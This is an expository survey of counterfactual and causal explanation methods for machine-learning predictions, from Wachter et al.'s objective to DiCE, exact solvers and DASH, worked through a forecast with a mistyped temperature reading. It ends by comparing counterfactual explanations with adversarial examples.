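# Counterfactual and causal explanations of machine learning predictions, and how far they can be trusted for deep models

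## What it means to ask why a model made a prediction

A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of the input for which the model gives a different, specified output. A causal explanation identifies what brought the output about, based on what would happen under an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value regardless of what normally determines it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give a counterfactual example in which a lender's model turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The applicant can use this without knowing how the model works internally.

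People sometimes ask why a model made a prediction because they doubt it. The prediction may rest on a representative pattern, which many training examples share and which holds for new cases of the same kind. Or it may rest on an anomalous input, which differs from the training data because the case is rare or was recorded wrongly. The output looks the same in either case. Whether an explanation can help a person tell the two apart depends on what it explains, which the word "why" doesn't specify.

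### What a trained model is

A trained model is a function from inputs to an output. The inputs, also called features, may be the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan form. The output may be a label, a number or a word. An engineer chooses the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and leaves a large set of numbers, the parameters, to be set by training. Training compares the model's outputs with the correct answers in a collection of past cases, the training data, and adjusts the parameters until the errors are small. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) describes this as selecting one model from the library of models that the architecture permits. After training, the parameters are fixed, and they determine the output for any given input. The paper also points out that a "prediction" in machine learning need not concern the future or a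 new case. A network that labels a patch of lymph-node tissue as cancerous predicts the label, even though the label describes the tissue as it already is, and even if the patch was in the training data.

A deep network is a function of this kind with a great many parameters, in layers. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, show what gets lost in the move from a simple model to a network. Their imaginary researcher predicts the math grades of students in Portuguese schools, at first from a single feature, the grade in Portuguese. The fitted line is 10.46 + 0.77x, where x is how far a student's Portuguese grade lies above the average. Both numbers have a plain reading: an average language student can expect about 10.5 in math (out of 20), and each extra point in Portuguese goes with about three quarters of a point more. The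 researcher then fits a three-layer network to all the features in the dataset:

y = σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, adds constants b, and applies a simple fixed function σ. The mean squared error on students outside the training data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but individual weights no longer correspond to anything about students. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights. Reading the parameters therefore doesn't explain why a deep network made a prediction, so people have to probe the function from outside or develop special tools for examining its interior.

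The question differs between models that classify and models that forecast. A classifier picks a label from a fixed list, so a different output is another label. A forecasting model estimates a quantity at a later time, usually from its recent history and exogenous variables, which are inputs such as temperature or price that the forecast quantity does not determine. Almost any change to the input shifts the forecast a little, so someone has to specify how large a shift counts as a different output. A model's number is also often used to make a decision, and Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, insist on explaining the decision separately from the number. A lender may accept an applicant with a fairly high estimated probability of default if the interest rate is high enough, so explaining the probability does not explain the decision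 to lend.

### A forecast with one bad input

Electricity demand makes a compact example. Let D be today's demand in gigawatts (GW) and T the mean temperature over today and tomorrow in degrees Celsius, and let the forecast be

tomorrow's demand = 10 + 0.5D + 0.4 max(0, 15 − T) + 0.6 max(0, T − 22).

The third term is heating, which adds 0.4 GW for every degree below 15. The last is cooling, which adds 0.6 GW for every degree above 22. Between those temperatures both are zero. The formula is an invented stand-in for a trained network and has six parameters instead of millions, but many deep networks use the same max(0, ·) function for σ. Its shape is realistic enough. *e4clim 1.0* (2018), an energy and climate model applied to Italy, also computes demand from straight-line pieces with separate thresholds for heating and cooling. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual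 Nodes* (2025) reports a V-shaped relation between temperature and demand in utilities' hourly data, with its lowest point near 57°F (about 14°C).

On a January day D is 30 and T is 4.0. The heating term is 0.4 × 11 = 4.4, and the forecast should be 10 + 15 + 4.4 = 29.4 GW. But the temperature is logged without its decimal point, so the model receives T = 40. The heating term falls to zero, the cooling term becomes 0.6 × 18 = 10.8, and the forecast is 35.8 GW, more than a fifth too high. The arithmetic is correct, and the formula does not include the month, which would show that 40 degrees is implausible.

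According to *Exploring Physical-Based Constraints in Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2022), temperature is the most used feature in many short-term models of electricity demand. It comes from commercial weather services or other outside sources, which exposes the models to faulty data and attacks.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks why the model forecast 35.8 GW may want to know which features of the input moved the output. The answer depends on the fitted function and this one input, and here it is mostly the temperature. This is the easiest kind of causal question to settle because, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues note, anyone with access to a computer system can change an input and observe the output, which is seldom possible with causes in nature. Researchers who study the insides of networks ask a related question about neurons and layers instead of features.

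Asking why a model made a prediction can also mean asking which training examples made it behave this way. Training-data attribution estimates how a prediction would change if particular examples were removed from the training data. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the most direct method, leave-one-out, which retrains the model without one example and compares its outputs with the original model's. Doing this for every example takes too much computation for large networks, so much of the research develops approximations that need less. *MAGIC* (2025) treats attribution as the problem of finding a function that predicts the resulting model's output directly from a choice of training data. An example can influence a prediction without visibly resembling it, and the survey *Understanding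 AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes tracing this influence from searching for training text that a model reproduces nearly word for word.

Suppose engineers had fitted the demand formula to ten years of daily records. The forecast at T = 40 would depend on the hot days, because only they carry information about the cooling slope of 0.6. Removing one hot day would hardly change the slope, but if all of them were removed, the records could not determine it. The training examples behind this January forecast are therefore high-summer days, a list that an engineer would find odd.

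The question may instead be about the world, such as what would make a country use 35.8 GW tomorrow. Air conditioners in a heat wave might, or heaters in a severe cold spell, but nothing will this time, because demand is heading for about 29 GW. Freiesleben and colleagues call the study of the model "model audit" and the study of the phenomenon "scientific inference", and they criticize interpretation methods for often confusing the two. They argue that even a good model supports only conclusions about association unless one adds further assumptions. The slope of 0.77 in the grades example, for instance, is not evidence that extra Portuguese lessons would improve anyone's math.

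Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own proposal. A counterfactual describes what a belief or score depends on, even when the belief is silly. If someone trusts a man because he is a Capricorn, his star sign explains the trust but has no bearing on whether he deserves it. In practice, people still often confuse explaining a prediction with explaining the phenomenon being predicted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that published applied papers have claimed, based on attribution scores, that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. No standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong assumptions about how the data arose. Explaining the phenomenon itself requires a causal model of the world, such as a structural causal model, which is a set of equations describing how each variable is produced by its causes and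 by unobserved influences.

The world in question includes the thermometer and the log. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, Tim Miller (2017) imagines a conversation with a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. The user asks why a picture was labeled "spider" and not "beetle", and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how it arrived at eight, and it highlights the legs it counted. Finally, the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it refers to the training set. For the January forecast, the second question matters most, because we need to know where the 40 came from. Miller's program counts the legs itself, but the demand formula is given the temperature, so analyzing the formula can't reveal the lost decimal point.

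### Why this rather than that

An engineer who asks about the forecast rarely wants to know everything that went into it. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that what counts as an answer depends on the second half. A peasant in India explains a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to store enough food. They don't disagree, because the peasant is asking why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the official is asking why it came to India rather than to other countries that also had a drought. In Lipton's account, a good answer leaves out what the two cases share and cites a cause that made the difference between them, typically one that is present in the first case and has no counterpart in the second.

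Miller calls the two halves of the question the fact and the foil. He reports that people mostly ask why when something surprises them, and that the foil is what they had expected, which they often leave unspoken. This makes an explanation program harder to design, because it has to guess the foil or ask for it. The foil also makes the explanation shorter, because only the differences between the fact and the foil need explaining.

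The choice of foil can expose the bad temperature or hide it. The day before, with the same D and a temperature of 5 degrees, the forecast was 29.0 GW. If we ask why today's forecast is 35.8 GW rather than 29.0, the answer is the temperature, because nothing else differs, and anyone who checks it will find 40. The foil could instead be a July day that really did have a mean of 40 degrees, with D at 36 GW, when the formula gave 38.8 GW. Today's forecast is lower than that one because D is 6 GW lower. This explanation is correct, but it leaves out the temperature, which is the same in both cases.

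Miller also warns against confusing a foil with a counterfactual. The foil is another outcome (a forecast of 29.0), while the counterfactual in a causal claim is another state of the cause (a lower temperature). A counterfactual explanation of a prediction includes both the changed input and the output it would produce.

Philosophers still disagree about whether all explanations are contrastive. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes the views that all of them are, that none really is, and that the dispute is merely about language. Whichever view is right, contrastive explanations have a clear advantage for finding faults. Lipton gives the example of a car belching black smoke. A complete list of the smoke's causes would include many things the engine needs to run, and removing one of them might stop the car from working. The owner would do better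 to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

### Scores and changes

The most popular tools explain a prediction by assigning scores to parts of the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, words like "Posting" and "Host" had large scores, though they have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. An explanation can therefore expose a bad basis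 for a prediction, at least when the reader knows enough to see that the basis is absurd.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed scores based on Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among players. Their method, SHAP, starts from the average prediction, adds the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the average and the actual prediction. For simplicity, we can replace the average with the forecast for a typical January day, which is 28.0 GW when D = 28 and T = 5. The forecast of 35.8 GW is 7.8 GW higher, with demand accounting for 1.0 GW of the difference and temperature for 6.8 GW.

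A counterfactual instead describes what would have happened if an input had been different. If the logged temperature had been 4.0, the forecast would have been 29.4. This can't be worked out from the score of 6.8. One more degree would add 0.6 GW, not 6.8, and at the cold end of the formula more warmth lowers the forecast. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same point about credit scoring. An applicant who learns that income and loan amount were the two most important features still can't tell whether changing one of them would be enough, or whether even changing both would fail. The applicant could tell from a counterfactual, but somebody has to find it first. The 4.0 used above is the true reading, which an algorithm searching for the smallest sufficient change doesn't have.

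### Could an explanation have revealed the error?

The forecast alone could not reveal the wrong temperature reading. A cold spell with D = 38 and T = −2 also gives exactly 35.8 GW, and in that case the model would be working as intended. An attribution score is more useful because it directs attention to the temperature, and an engineer who sees 40 degrees beside a January date will recognise the error. This is easy with two inputs, but a deep network may take in thousands of readings, many of them without an obvious normal range, and the explanation may show only a few. A harder problem is that the model would receive the same two numbers on a summer day with D = 30 and a real mean temperature of 40 degrees, so any explanation that an algorithm computes from the model and the input alone would be the same.

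## Counterfactual explanations and how the smallest change is found

A program that explains the January forecast does not have the true temperature, so it must search for a changed input that produces a different forecast. Many inputs would do this, so the program needs a rule for choosing among them. Wachter and colleagues include such a rule in their definition of a counterfactual explanation, which changes the values of certain variables, keeps everything else the same, and ideally makes the smallest possible change.

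A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the desired output for it, which anyone with access to the model can check with a single run. Proximity (how small the total change is) and sparsity (how few features change) are less clear-cut because they depend on how one measures a change.

### The objective and the search

Wachter and colleagues run training in reverse, holding the model's weights fixed and adjusting the input. Given an original input x and a target output y′, they look for the x′ that minimizes

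λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model. The first term is the squared gap between the output and the target, and it vanishes when x′ hits the target. The second is the distance from the original input. The weight λ sets how much distance is worth paying to close the gap. For d, Wachter and colleagues add up the absolute changes in all features, after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of its values from their median. Dividing by the spread makes features with different units comparable, and a few extreme records hardly affect the median. Adding absolute values, rather than squares, tends to concentrate the change in a few features.

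Suppose a grid operator's software raises an alarm whenever the forecast exceeds 33 GW, and an engineer asks what would have brought the forecast of 35.8 GW down to 33. On the cooling slope of 0.6, closing the 2.8 GW gap takes 2.8 / 0.6 = 4.7 degrees, so T must fall from 40 to 35.3. Changing demand instead takes 2.8 / 0.5 = 5.6 GW, so D must fall from 30 to 24.4. If the standard deviation (which can stand in for the median absolute deviation here) is 8 °C for T and 4 GW for D, the first change is 0.58 standard deviations and the second is 1.4. Mixing the two doesn't help, because one standard deviation of temperature changes the forecast by 4.8 GW and one of demand changes it by only 2.0. The explanation is therefore "had the temperature been 35.3 °C, the forecast would have been 33 GW."

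That is true of the model, but the real temperature was 4.0, and nothing in the objective favors the real value. Wachter and colleagues want people to use counterfactuals to check their records for errors, and they argue that treating errors in different features as independent is sensible for this purpose. They also note that summing absolute differences corresponds to assuming a Laplace distribution of errors, in which larger errors are exponentially less likely. Errors from lost decimal points don't follow that distribution. This one moved T by 36 degrees, or 4.5 standard deviations, while a search for the smallest error stops at 35.3. A distance that gave a small penalty to a factor-of-ten change could have led to 4.0, but somebody would have had to suspect that fault before choosing the distance.

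We can solve the problem by hand with two inputs, but for a network Wachter and colleagues use the gradient, which shows how steeply the objective rises or falls as each input changes, and take many small steps downhill. They use Adam, a standard training algorithm, and say that any optimizer able to train the model works about equally well. After each search they compare the output with the target, and if it isn't close enough they raise λ and search again. In the demand example, the search settles where another small step would add as much to the distance as it would take off the weighted gap, which leaves the forecast 0.104/λ GW above the target. The forecast is 34.0 GW with λ = 0.1, 33.1 GW with λ = 1 and 33.01 GW with λ = 10. Even 33.01 GW would set off the alarm, so a program that needs a valid counterfactual has to check that the result is valid instead of assuming that the minimum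 is.

A downhill search can also stop in the wrong place. If it starts at T = −10 with D = 30, the heating term puts the forecast at 35 GW. Warming lowers the forecast, and the search stops near −5 °C, where the forecast is about 33 GW, because further warming would push it well below the target before it rose again on the cooling side. The explanation, "had it been −5 °C", is nearly valid but 5.6 standard deviations from the original. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random inputs and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other end points as alternative explanations.

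### What the choice of distance decides

Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. The network has 941 weights and two hidden layers of 20 neurons. They asked what changes would have given each student an average predicted grade (a score of 0). For a Black student with a predicted score of −0.77, the answers were as follows.

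| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared changes, scaled by spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute changes, scaled by spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The unscaled distance produces a grade average of 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at 4, because grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so a change of 2 adds little to the distance. The demand example has the same weakness. Without scaling, a change of 4.7 degrees counts as smaller than a change of 5.6 GW, so the search changes the temperature. If the temperature were recorded in Fahrenheit, the same change would count as 8.4, and the search would change the demand instead.

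The dataset codes race as 0 or 1, but the gradient search treated it as continuous and at first returned values like −0.3. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. For both Black students among their five examples, the counterfactual included a change of race, which is evidence that the prediction depends on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant. For example, the explanation "had it been 35.3 °C" doesn't mention D, although D contributes 15 of the 35.8 GW.

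### Sampling outward from the input

Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals and a model smooth enough to have them. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) describes Growing Spheres, a method that needs neither gradients nor training data. It draws random inputs from a small ball around the original and runs the model on each. If any of them falls in another class, the ball may be too big to reveal the nearest boundary, so the method halves the radius and draws again until none does. It then samples from successive shells, each a little farther out, until one contains an input with a different class, and keeps the closest such input.

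Random points differ from the original in every feature, so a second stage reduces the number of changed features. It restores the original value of the feature that changed least, checks that the class is still different, and repeats this until another reset would undo the change of class. Laugel and colleagues tried this on a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, that used 58 features to predict whether an article on the website Mashable would get more than 1,400 shares. For one article predicted to be unpopular, the final explanation changed two features, both measures of how widely people had shared related material.

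The second stage is only a rule of thumb. Suppose we treat forecasts above 33 GW and all other forecasts as two classes. The shells around the January input first reach the boundary near T = 36.0 and D = 29.2, because the straight-line distance is shorter when the change is spread across both inputs. Resetting D to 30 raises the forecast to 33.4, back above the 33 GW alarm. The method therefore keeps both changes, although lowering the temperature alone to 35.3 would have been enough.

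### Several counterfactuals at once

One counterfactual may suggest a change that the person can't make. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, present DiCE, which searches for a set of k counterfactuals together. Papers disagree about where to put λ, and Mothilal and colleagues put it on the distance. If we keep it on the output term, as above, their objective is

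λ × (average output loss) + (average distance) − μ × (diversity)

and their settings correspond to λ = 2 and μ = 2. The output loss is no longer the squared gap. For a classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the squared gap keeps pulling the predicted probability toward 1 after the decision has already changed, which makes the changes larger than necessary. DiCE uses a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the output is past the threshold by a set margin.

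The diversity term is the determinant of a matrix whose entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1/(1 + the distance between them). For two counterfactuals, this equals 1 − 1/(1 + distance)², which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. In the demand example, using DiCE's distance, which averages over the features, the pair "35.3 °C" and "24.4 GW" has a diversity of about 0.75. The pair "35.3 °C" and "34.5 °C" has a diversity of only about 0.1, so the term favours giving the engineer one explanation for each feature.

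Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, loans and bail, with 500 inputs from each. Nearly all the counterfactuals it returned were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten. On the bail data, most of the ten from the next best method were invalid or duplicates. DiCE's counterfactuals were less close to the original inputs, since a varied set has to include some that are farther away. In one example, the model predicted that a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school diploma would earn less than $50,000 a year. One counterfactual changes her to a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate, and another gives her professional school, marriage and a 57-hour work week. Marriage probably appears because married people in the data earn more. DiCE lets users fix features or limit their range, but its basic objective has no term for plausibility, which is how likely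 the changed input is under the distribution that real data come from.

### Exact search

Unlike these searches, exact methods can prove that no closer counterfactual exists. They use the fact that a network built from max(0, ·) functions is piecewise linear. Each function is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with its input passing through unchanged. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) represents each function by a switch that can be 0 or 1. Once all the switches are set, the rest of the network is linear, and finding the nearest counterfactual is a routine problem. The difficulty is the number of possible settings. The demand formula has only two switches, for heating and cooling, but a network with 20 neurons can have up to about a million combinations.

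Two kinds of software can search such combinations without trying them all. An integer-programming solver minimizes a quantity when some variables must be whole numbers, and a logic solver determines whether any values satisfy a list of conditions. Mohammadi and colleagues first check whether a counterfactual exists within a very small distance of the original. If there is none, they search the next band, doubling the outer limit each time. When a band contains a counterfactual, they repeatedly halve that band to find the nearest one to any chosen precision.

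Starting close to the original also makes the problem easier, because many switches can't change within a narrow band. Within one standard deviation of the January input, T lies between 32 and 48 °C, so the heating must be off and the cooling must be on. The program can therefore remove both switches, which leaves only linear arithmetic. For a deep network, the program first calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron can take within the band, then removes every switch that can't change between those limits.

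On networks with two layers of ten neurons, Mohammadi and colleagues' method found closer counterfactuals than DiCE and took less time. It also returned a counterfactual for every input, while DiCE failed on 2 of 500 inputs in one dataset. MACE, an earlier method that relied on a logic solver alone, might never finish on a network with as few as 20 neurons. Mohammadi and colleagues' method lost its speed advantage as the networks grew, and rounding problems in its solver sometimes led to a more distant counterfactual or none, despite the method's theoretical guarantee.

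### Fast search in deeper networks

*DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, October 2026) describes a search that aims for nearly exact results in a fraction of a second. It treats the target as a condition to satisfy rather than a term to weigh, so there is no λ. The search keeps a small collection of promising inputs that have not yet reached the target and improves them over at most ten rounds. Each round begins by changing one feature at a time. To choose the step, DASH uses the network's weights to calculate a limit on how fast the output can change with that feature. In the demand formula, the limit for temperature is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 GW per degree, so closing a gap of 2.8 GW by changing temperature alone takes at least 2.8 degrees, and smaller steps are not worth trying.

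DASH then takes the best of these inputs and treats the network as linear around each one. If distance is the sum of absolute changes, the best step in a linear model changes only the feature with the strongest effect per unit of distance. For the January input, that feature is temperature, at 4.8 GW per standard deviation, and the step is 2.8 / 4.8 = 0.58 standard deviations. This step lands exactly on 35.3 °C because the formula is linear all the way there. In a deep network the slope may change along the way, so DASH tries several step lengths. It also restarts from the original input, using slopes it found elsewhere. It keeps the closest valid counterfactual found so far, and at the end it tries to move that one back toward the original input while keeping it valid. Much of DASH's speed comes from evaluating candidates in large batches.

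Pal and colleagues compared DASH with nine other inexact methods on 9,000 cases, drawn from four tabular datasets and networks of 2 to 32 layers. In 94.6% of them, DASH returned a valid counterfactual within 5% of the smallest distance that any of these methods found, with a median time of 0.061 seconds. The next best method, PGD-bisect, did so in 41.1% of cases and took 0.298 seconds. It adapts a technique for finding adversarial examples, which are slightly changed inputs that make a model err although the true label is unchanged. An exact solver could certify the smallest distance in 3,448 cases, and DASH came within 1% of it in 82.7% of those. These cases all came from networks of at most eight layers, and the solver could finish each within a minute, so they may be easier than average.

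Which method does best also depends on the data. On a gene-expression dataset, with a network of more than 100,000 parameters, DASH came first when distance was the sum of absolute changes. PGD-bisect came first for straight-line distance and for the largest single change. On those two measures it reached the 5% mark in every case, while DASH reached it in at most 76.0% and 87.3% of cases, respectively. Even this network is small compared with those of more than ten million parameters that Wachter and colleagues were already writing about in 2017.

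### When the output is a number

The target for a forecast can be an exact value, a threshold or a range. Wachter and colleagues' squared gap uses an exact value, so it penalizes a forecast of 29.4 GW for missing 33 GW by 3.6 GW, even though 29.4 GW would also have kept the alarm off. A threshold is better for someone who cares only about the alarm, because any forecast of 33 GW or less is then valid. The nearest counterfactual is still 35.3 °C, but the true temperature of 4.0 °C is now valid too.

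A range suits someone who knows what a normal forecast looks like. If the engineer expects between 28.5 and 30.5 GW on a January day, the nearest temperature that gives such a forecast is 31.2 °C. This is still not a realistic winter temperature, because the search again stops at the first acceptable value. Pal and colleagues show how to handle ranges for several outputs at once, such as a forecast for each hour of a day. They measure how far each output lies outside its range and search until the largest of these distances is zero. They developed this method only in theory, and their experiments used only networks with a single output and two classes.

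### Why nobody can promise the smallest change

Exact solvers are slow partly because the problem itself is hard for some models. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) review the proven results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. For a single decision tree or a perceptron (a model that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs), an algorithm can find the nearest counterfactual in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For networks of max(0, ·) functions, deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is NP-complete. An efficient method that worked for every such network would also solve a large family of other hard problems efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

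Artelt and colleagues prove that, for inputs made of yes-or-no features, approximating the best counterfactual is hard too. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter and colleagues' objective within even an exponentially large factor of the best possible one. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer. They prove it by translating Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions, into the search for a counterfactual.

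These statements concern the worst case, and DASH's results suggest that typical cases can be much easier. Artelt and colleagues advise looking for a good counterfactual rather than the best one. They also say that the theory mostly does not cover continuous features such as temperature. A fast method can show that a particular change is enough to alter the output, but only an exact search can show that no smaller change would alter it.

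### Guarantees that exclude one another

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine properties that one might want from a method and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible, however much computing power is available. For example, no method can always return an explanation that consists only of values the input doesn't already have and guarantees a different class whatever the other features are.

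Amgoud and Cooper give the example of a classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favorite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it chooses the cinema. If the friend liked skiing, it would choose the mountains, so "had she liked skiing" is a valid counterfactual. But on a mild day it chooses the cinema even for a friend who likes skiing, so skiing doesn't rule out the cinema in general. They show that nearly all existing methods, including every one that minimizes a distance, give explanations of this weaker sort, which hold only while the rest of the input stays the same. The explanation "had it been 35.3 °C" is also of this sort, because with D at 35 instead of 30, the same temperature gives a forecast of 35.5 GW and the alarm stays on. A stronger explanation would be that a temperature between 15 and 22 °C keeps the alarm off for any D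 up to 46.

An engineer who distrusts the reading of 40 might prefer an explanation that doesn't name a replacement value, such as that any other temperature would have turned the alarm off. Amgoud and Cooper call this a necessary reason. They consider it better suited to people because one short statement covers every alternative, but they also prove that no method can always supply one. Here there is none for the temperature alone, since a reading of 39 would also have raised the alarm.

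## Counterfactuals and adversarial examples in deep networks

PGD-bisect, which began as a way of finding adversarial examples, also works for explanations because both tasks need a small change to the input that alters the output. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives an example of an attack, a handwritten 0 with a few stray dots around it that a network classifies as a 5.

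Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, present the overlap between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as a paradox. An adversarial example fits the definition of a counterfactual explanation, and the same program can compute both. Yet people treat a counterfactual explanation as a reason for the model's answer and an adversarial example as a sign that its answers are unreliable. If the two are identical, they must explain the same thing, so either the shared definition leaves something out or one of these attitudes is mistaken.

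### When the two searches reach the same point

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) worked out how similar the results of Wachter and colleagues' method are to those of two well-known adversarial attacks. They assumed that the model's score is linear near the input, so f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weights and a positive score means the desired class. They measured distance by the squared straight-line length of the change to the input.

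The demand formula is linear around the January input, so it can serve as a two-feature example. Let the score be 33 minus the forecast, which is positive when the alarm is off and starts at −2.8. With temperature and demand measured in standard deviations, w is (−4.8, −2.0). The target score s is 0, so the gap to close, m = s − f(x), is 2.8. Pawelczyk and colleagues put λ on the distance, but with λ on the output term, as before, the counterfactual minimizes

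λ (f(x′) − s)² + ‖x′ − x‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the change

δ = m w / (1/λ + ‖w‖²)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, here 27.04. As λ grows, δ approaches m w/‖w‖², which leads to the point where Growing Spheres first met the boundary, at 36.0 °C and 29.2 GW.

DeepFool, an attack from 2016, moves the input straight toward the nearest class boundary. Its step is −f(x) w/‖w‖², and because m = −f(x) when the target score is 0, it reaches the same 36.0 °C and 29.2 GW. The 2017 attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner minimizes the squared distance plus c times a penalty that is zero once the class has changed. Until the solution reaches the boundary, it is δ = c w, so setting c = m/‖w‖², or 0.104 here, gives the same point.

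Pawelczyk and colleagues also give a finite λ at which they say the methods coincide, but this value is wrong because their derivation drops a factor of 1/λ. In the demand example, it would leave the forecast at 33.10 GW and the alarm on. Their formula for δ is correct, and it implies that the counterfactual coincides with the two adversarial examples only in the limit.

For other settings they prove an upper bound on the distance between the counterfactual and the Carlini–Wagner example:

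‖ λm (I − wwᵀ/(1/λ + ‖w‖²)) − cI ‖ · ‖w‖

Here I is the identity matrix, wwᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of the weights, and the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. For DeepFool, f(x)I/‖w‖² replaces −cI. The bound can be very loose because it allows for movement at right angles to w, which neither method makes. With λ = 1 and c = 0.104, the two points in the demand example are 0.02 standard deviations apart, and the bound is 14. With λ = 10, they are 0.002 apart, but the bound rises to 145.

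Pawelczyk and colleagues then measured the distances on data about income, bail and credit, using logistic regression and a small network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 neurons. No distance exceeded its bound, and the bounds were tightest on the credit data. They also ranked the features by how much each method changed them. For the networks trained on the income and bail data, the rankings from Wachter and colleagues' method and from the two attacks had average correlations between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. The similarity therefore extends beyond exactly linear models, at least to small networks.

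These results depend on using the same distance for both tasks. Minimizing the distance Wachter and colleagues prefer, the sum of scaled absolute changes, would change only the temperature, to 35.3 °C, but an attacker could use that distance too.

### Distance and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues noticed the overlap and called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They still saw two differences, one of which was that the standard attacks use unsuitable distances, which favor tiny changes to many variables over larger changes to a few.

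If a model has n features with equal weights of size w and we measure straight-line distance, the formula for δ spreads the change evenly, so each feature moves by m/(nw). With two features, each moves by half of m/w, and the change is easy to state in a sentence. A small color photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, so if m and w stay the same, the change in each is too small to see.

Browne and Swift reply that changing only a few features isn't enough to make an explanation. They cite experiments by Su and colleagues, who visibly changed one pixel in each image and got a network to misclassify most of the images. Being told that a picture is classified as a "building" because of the redness of one pixel doesn't help anyone understand the network, even if it may be true.

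The other difference concerns what Wachter and colleagues call possible worlds. A counterfactual should describe something that could occur, but adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues concluded that researchers needed a better description of that space before counterfactuals could reliably explain image classifiers. Browne and Swift object that manipulated images are common, and that adversarial images have fooled networks even after being printed and photographed with poor cameras. They concede, though, that such precisely tuned noise is unlikely to arise by chance. Much of the original point therefore still holds, because adversarial images can be possible but implausible.

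*Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a method for explaining detectors of faked images, still requires a counterfactual change to be both noticeable and plausible, and treats anything less as an adversarial attack. The paper excludes an earlier method from its comparison because that method optimizes pixels directly and encourages plausibility only by keeping the change small.

### Meaning or error

Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in the meaning of what changes. People already use concepts such as income and grade averages to think about loans and admissions, so a change in them is informative even when it reveals a bad reason for the decision, such as race. A pixel value has almost no meaning by itself. The mathematics is the same for both kinds of input, so improving the search cannot supply the missing meaning.

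Browne and Swift suggest looking for meaning inside the network. In an invented example, the explanation might be that an image was labeled "building" because neuron 41435, which responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32, and that at 0.87 the label would have been "car". Browne and Swift admit that few neurons respond to only one kind of thing. Researchers have found one that responds to cats and foxes but also to cars.

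Freiesleben argues that the meaning of the features can't be the defining difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples, because adversarial examples also exist where every feature has a clear meaning. For example, a loan applicant could mislead a lender's model into approving her by claiming two more pets than she has.

Freiesleben's alternative starts from an imaginary classifier that is right about every input that has a correct label. One can still compute counterfactuals for this classifier. For an image of a 3, the search might return a similar-looking 9. But the classifier has no adversarial examples, because it never errs. The two concepts must therefore differ. For Freiesleben, the main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be.

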